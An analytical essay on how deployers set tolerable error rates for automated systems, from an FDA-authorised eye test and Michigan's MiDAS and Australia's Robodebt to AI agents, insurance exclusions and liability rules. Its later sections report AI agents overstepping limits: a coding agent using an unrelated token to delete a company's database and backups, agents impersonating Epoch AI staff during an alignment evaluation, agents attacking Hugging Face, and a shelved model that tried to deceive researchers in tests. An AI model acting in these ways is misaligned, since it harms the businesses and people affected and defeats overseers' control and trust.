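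### Accuracy targets for an eye test

In April 2018 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, authorised the first AI system to make a diagnosis without a doctor reading the images. IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. It tells a primary care clinic whether to refer the patient to an eye specialist.

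Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces the FDA's decision summary. Before its trial, the company had to set minimum targets of 85 percent for sensitivity, the share of diseased patients that the test catches, and 82.5 percent for specificity, the share of healthy patients that it clears. The trial enrolled 900 people at ten clinics, where staff with four hours' training photographed their eyes. Experts at a separate centre graded better photographs of the same eyes without seeing the software's results. The software caught 173 of 198 diseased patients (87.4 percent) and cleared 556 of 621 others (89.5 percent).

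In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) put sensitivity at 87.2 percent after adjusting for the deliberate recruitment of patients with poorly controlled diabetes. The 95 percent confidence interval was 81.8 to 91.2 percent, so the true figure could be below the target. The software also passed a looser test in the trial plan, meant to rule out poor performance, even when the researchers assumed it had been wrong about every patient without an expert grading.

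The FDA's summary explains the targets only as "reflecting anticipated enrollment numbers and prespecified regulatory requirements". It doesn't calculate the harm to a patient from a missed case. A small trial can demonstrate only a modest level of accuracy with confidence, so the size of the trial may have influenced the targets. A later eye test had to exceed 82 percent sensitivity and 87 percent specificity, according to Innolitics' *AEYE-DS*. This allowed the later test to miss a larger share of cases, which regulators probably would not have accepted if they had based the first target on the harm from a missed case.

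Harm mattered more in the decision to authorise the device. The FDA reasoned that a missed case could delay treatment, but that the disease progresses slowly and later screenings could catch it. A false alarm would send a patient to an eye specialist, whom people with diabetes should see every year anyway. The company submitted no evidence on what patients thought of these risks.

The comparison with existing care also favoured the software. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have the recommended eye exams, and Abràmoff and colleagues cite studies in which ophthalmologists using a common examination method caught 33, 34 or 73 percent of cases. If 242 of 1,000 patients had the disease, as in the trial, and half of those 242 saw a specialist who caught 73 percent of cases, about 88 would be diagnosed. Software that tested all 1,000 patients would flag about 211 of the 242. This is a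 strong argument for accepting a test that misses one case in eight, as long as the patients it flags then see a specialist.

The manufacturer also accepts contractual liability for the test, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes as an exceptional arrangement.

### Michigan's fraud software

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency started using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find people who had claimed benefits fraudulently. The agency was under pressure to find more of them. It had owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and the state's auditor had found that it might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024). Auditors looked for fraud that the agency had missed, but nobody counted the people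 it falsely accused.

Government Technology reported that until August 2015 MiDAS issued fraud findings without human review, on cases going back as far as 2007. Michigan charged a 400 percent penalty, while the federal minimum was 15 percent, according to the Michigan League for Public Policy. A false finding over $1,000 in benefits therefore led to a bill of $5,000 before interest, compared with $1,150 under the federal minimum.

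Repaid benefits went back to the fund that pays unemployed workers, but the penalties and interest went into a separate state account. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that this money grew from about $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and that legislators took $10 million of it to help balance the state budget.

People had 30 days to appeal. *Automated Stategraft*, a case study by Kohl, a law professor who represented some of the accused, reports that the agency sent many notices to addresses that were years out of date. Even a prompt appeal might not stop the agency from taking someone's money. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) describes how the agency billed Grant Bauserman $19,910 in December 2014. He protested in time, but the agency still took his tax refund the following June. In September it admitted that he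 had done nothing wrong and returned his money.

The state first reviewed 22,427 of the automated findings and decided that 20,965 (93 percent) were not fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reported a fuller review that August in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

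| How the agency reached the original finding | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer only | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Review by investigators roughly halved the error rate, but it was still very high. Most people whose fraud findings the state reversed had been overpaid but had not intended to cheat. The 93 percent error rate therefore applies to fraud findings, and the rate for overpayment findings would be much lower. But a fraud finding added a penalty of 400 percent of the benefits, which an honest mistake did not.

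The review covered only unappealed cases. Appeals had resolved another 4,955 cases, so people had contested about 7 percent of the findings.

Officials switched off the automated findings only after the matter became "a big enough issue in the papers", according to a vendor account that Kohl quotes. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) describes a federal court settlement under which staff now review every potential fraud case and the agency doesn't collect money while an appeal is pending. Legislators later cut the penalty to 100 percent.

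The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency set aside $20.8 million for refunds. By May 2017 only 13 percent of reversed fraud cases had led to one, partly because the agency had often collected nothing, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). A separate class action settled for $20 million, but it covered only people whose money the state had first taken on or after 9 March 2015, because the state's Supreme Court had ruled that earlier claims came too late (State of Michigan, 2022). About 3,000 of the roughly 40,000 people wrongly accused qualified, for an average of about $6,700 each before legal fees.

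The refunds and settlement together come to about $41 million, a little over a quarter of the penalty money. Nobody has published how much of the penalty money came from false findings, so it is unclear whether the state ultimately profited from the errors, though they looked profitable while MiDAS was running.

### Robodebt

Australia made a similar mistake on a larger scale. From 2016 its welfare agency, Centrelink, compared the fortnightly income that benefit recipients had reported with their annual income in tax records. If the two didn't match and the recipient couldn't explain why, software spread the annual figure evenly over the year.

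Suppose a man earned A$26,000 between July and December, then lost his job and claimed benefits from January to June. He correctly reported no income while on benefits. The software divided A$26,000 by 26 fortnights, assumed he had earned A$1,000 in each, and billed him to repay benefits he was entitled to. Some of Michigan's false findings had a similar cause, because employers reported wages by the quarter and the agency attributed them to weeks when the person had no work.

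In its 2015 budget, the federal government expected the scheme to save A$1.7 billion. Recipients who disputed a debt had to produce payslips, sometimes from several years earlier. Some won at a tribunal, but the government didn't appeal, so no higher court considered whether the method was legal, and Centrelink kept using it. A royal commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had advised as early as 2014 that this kind of averaging was inconsistent with the law.

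Robodebt ended because of a test case brought by Deanna Amato, a benefit recipient, with help from Victoria Legal Aid. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that her debt had no proper legal basis. In 2021 the court approved a class action settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, finding that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million.

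The government refunded the money it had collected and paid A$112 million more in the settlement. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million. Including the refunds, the total is about 1.8 times what it had collected, close to the double damages that UCHealth paid for its emergency billing rule. At that ratio, ignoring running costs, collecting unlawful debts would still make money on average if the chance of having to repay were below 56 percent.

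### Five features side by side

| | Approval before use | Visible, attributable harm | Who gains from an error | How easily victims can contest it | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft systems | Yes, the FAA | Yes, investigators publish the cause | Usually nobody | Families can sue afterwards | Manufacturer and airline |
| Eye test | Yes, the FDA | Rarely, since sight may fail years later | Nobody, when it misses a case | Patients rarely know | Manufacturer, by contract |
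| MiDAS | No | To the accused, but nobody counted | The state | 30 days, often with no notice | The state, for some victims |
| Robodebt | No | To the accused, but nobody counted | The federal government | With old payslips | The government, after lawsuits |
| Overcoded medical bill | No | Rarely | The provider | Patients can't check the codes | The provider, usually for a refund |

The systems in the first two rows have explicit error limits based at least partly on harm. In both cases, a regulator approves the system and the deployer doesn't profit from its errors. The other features fit this pattern less well. A patient whose eye disease goes undetected is less able to complain than Bauserman was, and the harm is harder to trace to the software. Visible harm probably helps to create regulators, but the eye test had to meet targets even though the harm from its errors is less visible.

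The five cases can't separate the effect of approval from the effect of who gains from an error, because the two always occur together. Two other cases help a little. No regulator approved the error rate at the bank in Deming's example, but the bank paid for its own mistakes and so had good reason to check every transaction. At Boeing, a regulator approved the system, but the company gained from underestimating the possible harm, and the limit failed. Both cases suggest that who gains from an error matters at least as much as whether anyone approves the system.

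These examples are a small and biased selection. MiDAS and Robodebt are well known because they went badly. A benefit agency that tested its software and kept false accusations rare would not have attracted lawsuits or a royal commission.

### Regulators count costs too

A limit set by harm could be seen as just another break-even calculation, since regulators don't demand safety at any price. The American government puts a dollar value on preventing a death, called the value of a statistical life, based on what people will pay to reduce small risks. The Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, used $13.7 million in 2024.

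The 2024 aviation rule also supports the objection. The FAA had proposed a numerical limit on how long certain hidden faults could go undetected. Commenters called it onerous and pointed out that European rules had no such requirement, so the agency moved it from the rule to optional guidance. It kept a similar limit for faults that would leave an aircraft one failure away from catastrophe. The FAA also concluded that the rule's benefits justified its costs, which was easy to show because manufacturers already had to meet nearly identical European requirements.

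Regulators weigh costs, but they count other people's losses as well as the manufacturer's. Suppose a safer part would cost $100 million across a fleet and cut the chance of a crash that kills 150 people by 10 percentage points. If each life is valued at $13.7 million, the benefit is about $206 million, so a regulator would require the part. If the manufacturer expected a crash to cost it $600 million in compensation and lost orders, its own benefit would be $60 million, so it would leave the part out. The regulator's comparison is the one in Hand's negligence formula, with the passengers' losses included.

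If the part cost $300 million, the regulator would leave it out too and accept the additional risk of a crash. The ban on catastrophic single failures is stricter, because a manufacturer can't avoid it by showing that a backup would cost more than the value placed on the lives it would save.

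## What the billing record predicts for AI agents

An AI agent is software that takes a series of actions on its own. A billing agent might read a clinical note, choose the codes, send the claim and contest any refusal. Other agents write and install computer code, answer customers, or buy things and send messages for their users. As with medical coding software, regulators usually don't approve an agent's error rate before it starts work, so whoever deploys it sets the limit.

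### Cheaper machines

The machine's break-even error rate is the human error rate plus (h − m) / d, where h and m are the human and machine costs per task and d is the deployer's cost per error.

Agents lower m quickly. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold, depending on the test and the level of performance. The cost of a whole task may fall more slowly, because an agent that takes more steps uses more computing.

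In the earlier example, a human coder cost $6 a claim, software cost $1 and an error cost the deployer $25. A 13-fold fall in the software's price would take it to about 8 cents and raise the break-even error rate from 25 to 28.7 percent. Free software would raise it only to 29 percent. Further price cuts hardly matter because the software was already so much cheaper than the coder.

They matter much more for tasks that nobody used to do. Suppose a correct sales message is worth V to the sender, and a wrong one is worth nothing and costs the sender d. Sending messages pays when the error rate is below

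(V − m) / (V + d)

If V is 20 cents, no company would pay $1 to write the message. If writing it costs 8 cents and a wrong message costs the sender 10 cents in complaints, the company makes money as long as fewer than 40 percent of its messages are wrong. If each wrong message also wastes 50 cents of the recipient's time, including that cost lowers the limit to 15 percent.

### Errors that build on one another

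An agent's error rate depends on how many steps its task has. If each step is right 99 percent of the time and errors are independent, an agent completes a 50-step task without a mistake only 60 percent of the time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses the same formula, accuracy per step raised to the power of the number of steps, and finds that the chance of success falls below one half at 69 steps. To complete 95 percent of 50-step tasks without a mistake, an agent could get only about one step in 1,000 wrong. A vendor could therefore correctly report 99 percent accuracy per step while a customer finds mistakes in 40 percent of 50-step tasks.

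In practice, an agent's errors are not independent. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) labelled each step of agents' runs as right or wrong. After a correct step, the next one was wrong 3.0 percent of the time in software engineering and 5.3 percent in tasks that involved operating a computer. After a wrong step, those rates were 40.4 and 58.1 percent. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats independent errors as a useful starting assumption, not a law. The evidence it reviews suggests that runs tend to go either well or badly wrong, and that researchers cannot yet reliably predict which.

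An agent can also recover from an error. The model in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* gives each run three possible states: clean, containing an error, and failed. Suppose a clean run has a 3 percent chance of picking up an error at each step, and a run with an uncorrected error has a 5 percent chance of failing at each step.

| Chance of correcting an error at each step | Runs that are clean after 50 steps |
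|---|---|
| 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 56% |
| 50% | 84% |

Catching mistakes early can therefore matter more than making fewer of them, but how much a deployer will spend on catching them still depends on d.

Long tasks also add a kind of error that medical coding software rarely makes. Agents summarize their earlier work to save space, and *The Horizon Gap* warns that the summary can omit a safety instruction given at the start because it has not come up since. For example, an agent could lose an instruction never to contact patients directly just before it drafts an email to one.

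### Review becomes the main cost

A $3 human review made up 75 percent of the cost of a reviewed claim when software cost $1 a claim. With software at 8 cents, it makes up 97 percent. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models this imbalance, in which the cost of automating a task keeps falling while human time limits how much anyone can check. The paper concludes that deploying unverified systems becomes "privately rational" because the firm keeps the gains and shares the risks with everyone else. This is a theoretical result, but the routing threshold for medical claims, r / (c × d), leads to the same conclusion. Cheaper software doesn't change r (the cost of a review), c (the share of errors a review catches) or d.

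Longer tasks make review more expensive and less likely to catch errors. Suppose that reading a 50-step run costs $15 and the reviewer catches half of the errors. If an error costs the deployer $25, review is worthwhile only when the chance of an error exceeds 120 percent, so the deployer would never review anything. If the deployer counted the full $100 cost of an error, it would review any run with more than a 30 percent chance of being wrong. Checking only the final step is cheaper but catches few errors. The final step looked correct in 84.1 percent of the failed runs in *Locating Hidden Failures*.

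Deployers also struggle to choose which runs to review. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, one reported score for predicting failure came from comparing runs of different tasks. Among attempts at the same task, early predictions are hardly better than chance. A router built on such predictions might send difficult tasks to a person but would miss an easy task that was going wrong.

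A second AI could do the checking for a few cents. If its review costs 10 cents and catches 30 percent of errors, it saves money whenever the chance of an error is above 1.3 percent, so the deployer would have it check almost everything. This is the best reason to doubt that agents will lead to less checking. Catalini and colleagues object that AI reviewers share blind spots with the AI they review and create false confidence. If so, the reviewer would catch fewer than 30 percent of serious errors, and only human checks of a sample could measure how many it misses.

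### Actions that cannot be undone

A payer can recover an overpayment, but some of an agent's mistakes are permanent. In April 2026, a coding agent working for PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, ran into a problem with its credentials. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's live database, along with the backups. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the deletion took about nine seconds and that nobody had to confirm it.

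If a wrong deletion costs $100,000, a $3 confirmation that catches two-thirds of mistakes saves money on average if the chance of a mistake is above one in 22,000. PocketOS had given the agent written safety rules, but the token allowed the deletion and the cloud platform did not require a second approval. The platform could have added that step at the lowest cost, but PocketOS and its customers bore the loss.

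Agents can also harm people who have no dealings with the deployer. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists three events in October 2026 in which agents probed Epoch's website and impersonated its staff. The events resulted from an alignment evaluation involving an outside company, Trajectory Labs. The agents reached no private data, but Epoch still had to investigate. An insurer and a hospital can negotiate over errors in their next contract, but Epoch had no contract in which to set a limit.

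### Four predictions

If deployers tolerate errors up to the point where they stop paying, agents should produce the following patterns.

| Prediction | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Deployers keep careful human review only where errors cost them money | Careful review of errors that only outsiders pay for |
| Errors that favour the deployer last longest | Deployers fix overcharges as quickly as undercharges |
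| Limits tighten when the other side automates its checks or a court assigns liability, more than when someone reports harm | Limits that tighten after bad publicity alone |
| Losses gather on the people least able to contest them | Small customers recover as much of their losses as large ones |

These predictions are testable only if d is limited to costs that an outsider could estimate in advance, such as refunds, rework, damages and lost customers. If d also includes every possible embarrassment, the theory can explain any decision after the fact.

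### Where people still check

Billing fits the first prediction. Hospitals and insurers pay for searches that find missed revenue, while Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they denied.

Software companies have a strong reason to check the code that agents write, because faulty code breaks their own products. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites practitioners' reports of systems that produce large amounts of code but still require a person to approve it. Approval does not guarantee careful review, however. The number of reviewers does not grow with the number of agents, and a reviewer who skims a long change is weighing the effort of checking against the risk of missing a mistake. In an experiment on people who accept wrong AI answers, participants checked more carefully when checking took less effort or when the consequences of a mistake were more obvious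 to them, as the break-even rule would predict for an individual reviewer. Nearly all of this evidence predates agents that work for long periods.

Epoch AI's evaluation of work for its own use also fits the prediction. In November it tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its staff's work, and none met its standard for employees. A research group loses credibility when it publishes bad data, so it has reason to set a high bar. One organisation's test cannot show what a company would accept for work that affects only outsiders.

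The PocketOS deletion points the other way. The company had no confirmation step, though it would have paid almost nothing for one that might have saved its database. Managers may underestimate rare losses, or never learn what access an agent has. If so, some deployers tolerate more errors than break-even, against their own interests, and outsiders would face even greater risks than the formula predicts.

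### Which errors last

Mistakes that favour an agent's deployer should take longer to find than mistakes that cost the deployer money, because the losses appear only in somebody else's accounts.

A company may be quick to object when its chatbot makes a mistake in a customer's favour. Air Canada's bot promised a passenger a discount that the airline later refused to honour. Schneier (2026), a security writer, reports in *AI and Liability* that the airline argued the bot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A Canadian tribunal ruled for the passenger in 2024. If the bot had quoted too high a fare, the passenger would have had to notice the error. Schneier argues that a company should not be able to honour its chatbot's statements when it wants to and disown them when it doesn't.

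Billing offers the most evidence, though much of it concerns higher bills rather than incorrect ones. The Peterson Health Technology Institute describes a health system with several hospitals that saw level 5 visits rise by 5 percent and level 4 visits by returning patients rise by 7 percent after it introduced a scribe. Revenue rose by $1,004 per provider per month. Insurers at the institute's workshop reported that coding intensity increased as soon as hospitals switched such tools on. A hospital has little reason to find out how much of the extra revenue comes from overcoding, though it would investigate an equal loss within weeks.

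Errors could also last because they are hard to see, whoever gains from them. UCHealth's rule for emergency visits helps test this explanation. Many of its coders saw the problem and complained, yet the claims in the settlement span more than three years, which suggests that UCHealth's gain mattered as well as visibility. Settling the question for agents would take a log of errors showing when each began, when the deployer fixed it, and who gained, and nobody has published one.

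### Courts and regulators

On 9 June 2026 the Regional Court of Munich held Google directly liable for false claims in AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. According to *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026), the summaries had linked two Munich publishers to scams, although none of the cited sources did. Google argued that users know AI makes mistakes and can check the sources. The court rejected this argument and treated the summaries as Google's own statements.

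Tests earlier in the year had found mistakes in about 10 percent of the summaries. Schneier calculates that at more than five trillion searches a year, Google would produce 16,000 wrong summaries a second. That is too high because it assumes that every search produces a summary, but even a tenth of it would be 1,600 a second. Google had tolerated this error rate while the harm fell on people such as Ashley MacIsaac, a Canadian fiddler whom a summary falsely identified as a sex offender and who is now suing. If liability matters more than reports of harm, the summaries should now improve more in Germany than in countries without such a ruling. Researchers could test that by asking the same questions in several countries before and after further rulings.

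American law is less settled. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) calls the question "wide open". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, has brought at least 13 cases in its campaign against deceptive AI, all over what companies claimed about their products, according to Nair's *The FTC Has Policed 13 AI Cases. None Target Agent Behavior* (2026). In September the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said he would keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools", though Brinsa notes that no rule or court decision yet backs his remarks. In a 2024 dissent that Brinsa also cites, Ferguson argued that a provider whose product has lawful uses should be liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use it to break the law. That approach would put much of the responsibility on deployers. Juries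 might also hold deployers responsible. Monroy argues in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat an agent's unexpected behaviour as foreseeable and as evidence of weak safeguards.

In billing, liability and regulation have changed limits more clearly than complaints have. Cigna began automatic downcoding despite physicians' objections and stopped in Maryland only after the regulator ordered it to. No published study compares hospitals' codes before and after insurers began automated checks, so it is unknown whether the checks have made hospitals code more cautiously.

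### A model that OpenAI did not release

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, without a court order or a lawsuit over it. The model was supposed to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI scrapped the planned October release because its researchers raised concerns. In tests the model had tried to deceive researchers and had acted beyond the scope of its tasks, reports Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*. The company confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

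OpenAI tightened its limit before the model had harmed any customer, which is evidence against the prediction that limits tighten mainly after companies are held liable. A company that cared only about costs it could already measure might have sold the model with a warning.

Several other explanations would fit the break-even account. An agent that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a worse product, and the customers who deploy it would bear the consequences of many of its mistakes. Waiting was also fairly cheap, because OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and so had a strong model to sell. By mid-November Epoch AI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra, so the delay may have cost OpenAI only weeks of sales.

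Reputation and the threat of regulation are a third possibility. TechSpot reports that OpenAI slowed its development after its own agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and other organisations. Little more than a week before OpenAI announced the slowdown, Senator Bernie Sanders had threatened AI companies with action in the Senate unless they slowed down. The attack and the threat came so close together that their effects are hard to separate. Either way, OpenAI acted before a court made it pay for the attack, whereas billing companies have seldom acted on overcharges before a court made them pay. Attacks by AI agents make international news and a $50 overcharge on an emergency visit does not, so publicity may well limit spectacular errors better than small ones.

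### Insurers withdraw cover

Insurers have restricted what they cover while courts are still working out who is liable. In January 2026 ISO, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, made available three exclusions for generative AI. The broadest stops a company's general liability policy from covering injury, property damage and certain other harms, such as defamation, that arise from generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) quotes a lawyer who calls these forms "the spark of this AI exclusion boom".

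By April, Chubb, Travelers, AIG, Berkshire Hathaway and W.R. Berkley had filed to use the exclusion forms or their own versions, according to Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*. A review of filings with state regulators found 2,369 exclusion records in force in 49 states by mid-2026. The review counted filings rather than policies, so it does not show how many companies have lost cover. No state-approved product replaces the missing cover, according to Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*.

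An exclusion changes d. While a policy covers an agent's mistakes, the insurer pays most of the damages and the deployer pays a premium. When the cover ends, the deployer pays the damages, so it should tolerate fewer errors if it knows that it has lost cover. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) tells insurance brokers that most of their clients have not checked their policies, and that exclusions are spreading to professional liability policies. Erin Kenneally, interviewed in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), makes a similar point about companies losing cover. Her business plans to sell insurers evidence for pricing AI risk, so it benefits if companies worry about this.

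New insurers are starting to cover AI risks that others exclude. A San Francisco startup called Harbor raised $10 million to monitor a company's agents, block bad actions and cover the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Harbor would lose money on each error it failed to block, so it has a reason to set a lower acceptable error rate than its customer would. Its results will help show whether anyone can estimate agents' error rates well enough to price the coverage.

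### Who can contest an agent's mistake

In the Munich case, two businesses could afford to sue. MacIsaac is well known enough for the newspapers to report his case. Someone who is turned down by a landlord because a summary wrongly linked them to a crime, and who never learns why, can't contest the error. The known cases therefore come from those who could, and don't show how much harm others suffered.

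Small companies that deploy agents may be as vulnerable to the agents' mistakes as small medical practices are to insurers' across-the-board payment cuts. A large company has lawyers to read its insurance policy and enough cash to survive a mistake. A small firm whose agent harms a customer's business may have neither, and if it goes bankrupt, the customer bears the loss.

Agents could also help the weaker side. When an appeal costs $25, contesting a $50 cut is worthwhile for a physician only if the chance of winning is above 50 percent. An agent that prepared the appeal for $1 would lower that threshold to 2 percent. Patients, who appeal few of the refusals they receive, could gain even more. Insurers can automate their replies too, so the advantage may not last, but a patient who appeals is still better off than one who gives up. The prediction about losses will be wrong if ordinary people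 get capable agents and companies have to respond to them.

Shopping agents are an early test. Visa and OpenAI have announced a partnership on agents that buy things for their users, and Schneier asks whether Visa will take responsibility for a purchase the user didn't want. American law caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card charges at $50. But a user who told an agent to shop may have legally authorised the charge, even if the agent bought the wrong thing. If users have to argue with the shop, the card company and the agent's vendor over a $40 mistake, many will keep the item.

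### Where billing is a poor guide

Most billing errors involve money that somebody can refund, which puts the payer roughly back where it was, apart from the delay. A refund can't restore a deleted database whose backups are gone, so an error rate that is tolerable in billing could be far too high for agents that can delete data, publish content or send messages.

Hospitals and insurers also deal with each other for decades, and both employ people to look for errors. An insurer that finds a pattern of overcoding can reduce the next year's rates. But an AI agent can contact thousands of strangers once each. They have no future contract to bargain over, and each loses too little from an error to investigate it.

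Billing has auditors, a written code set and many years of published error rates, yet experts often disagree about whether a code is right. Most agents' work has no official definition of an error. For example, nobody can say what share of a personal assistant agent's messages are wrong until someone decides whether a tactless but accurate email counts as an error.

These differences suggest that agents' errors will be controlled less well than billing errors, but other differences suggest the opposite. A customer notices at once when a coding agent breaks a software product, whereas few patients can tell that a visit billed as 99284 should have been billed as 99283. Where buyers can see the mistakes and switch vendors, competition should lower the acceptable error rate. If the deployer keeps records of every step an agent takes, an investigator can often reconstruct its mistake more easily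 than a medical coder's reasons for choosing a code. Ferguson said that when companies claimed a system had escaped control, the audit trails later showed that it had done what it was told.

Personal agents also split the deployer's role among several parties. A hospital that automates its coding both chooses the software and keeps the savings. With a shopping agent, the user saves time, the vendor earns a fee and the shop makes a sale. The vendor controls the error rate but may pay for none of the errors, so the gap between the error rate the vendor accepts and the rate the user would accept could be wider than the corresponding gap in billing.

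### What would move the limit

Each of the main proposals for reducing errors changes a different term in the calculation.

| Measure | Term it changes | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for all harm | Raises d, the deployer's cost per error | A deployer can't pay more than it owns |
| Random checks by outsiders | Raise q, the chance of detection | Repayment alone still leaves no penalty |
| Deployer must prove its action was right | Raises the number of disputes that victims bring and win | Some complaints will be false |
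| Insurance priced by risk | Turns a rare, large loss into a regular cost | A flat premium gives no reason to check |
| Smaller payment gaps between codes | Lowers G, the gain from an overcharge | Underpays providers whose patients are sicker |

Liability has the most direct effect and would lower the limit in the coding example from 25 to 10 percent. Courts would still have to divide the cost among the firm that built the model, the firm that built the agent and the firm that gave it access. Brinsa suggests asking who set the instructions, who supplied the credentials and who made the request, because an agent's power to do damage comes from the access people gave it.

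Regulators who make more random checks can rely less on ruinous penalties, which courts seldom impose in full. If an error gains the deployer G and auditors find a share q of such errors, the penalty that removes the expected profit is G × (1 − q) / q, on top of repayment. For a $50 overcharge, that is $4,950 if auditors find 1 percent of errors, $450 if they find 10 percent, and $50 if they find half. The Peterson Health Technology Institute's participants also suggested that providers disclose when AI helped to choose a code, so that auditors would know where to sample.

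Shifting the burden of proof helps people who would never complain. An insurer that wrongly refuses a $1,000 treatment gains about $896 on average at current appeal rates. If every refusal went automatically to an independent reviewer who reversed 82 percent of the wrong ones, and each review cost the insurer $45, the average gain would fall to $135. A penalty of about $165 for each reversal would eliminate the remaining gain. A similar rule for agents could make a deployer lose any dispute in which it cannot produce the record of what its agent did. Deployers would then have a reason to keep records that might show their own mistakes.

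Insurance matters most when a mistake could cost more than the company using the agent owns. Suppose each task an agent performs has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a $1 million loss to other people. The expected loss is $10 a task, but a company with $200,000 in assets can lose only that much, so its own expected loss is $2. A review that costs $3 a task and catches two-thirds of such mistakes would reduce the total expected loss by $6.67 but the company's by only $1.33, so the company would skip it. If the law required insurance and the premium fell by $6.67 a task for companies that did the review, the company would do it.

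The institute's participants also proposed lower prices for level 4 and 5 visits at practices whose coding suddenly rises. If the gap between two codes fell from $50 to $25, a practice would earn half as much from an undetected overcharge, and no one would have to prove that any code was wrong. But the practice would also earn less for patients who really needed a level 5 visit.

For actions that cannot be undone, a design rule may work better than any limit on errors. The equivalent of the FAA's ban on catastrophic single failures would be a rule that no single credential can delete both a live database and its backups. Under that rule, the agent at PocketOS could have made the same mistake without the company losing its data.
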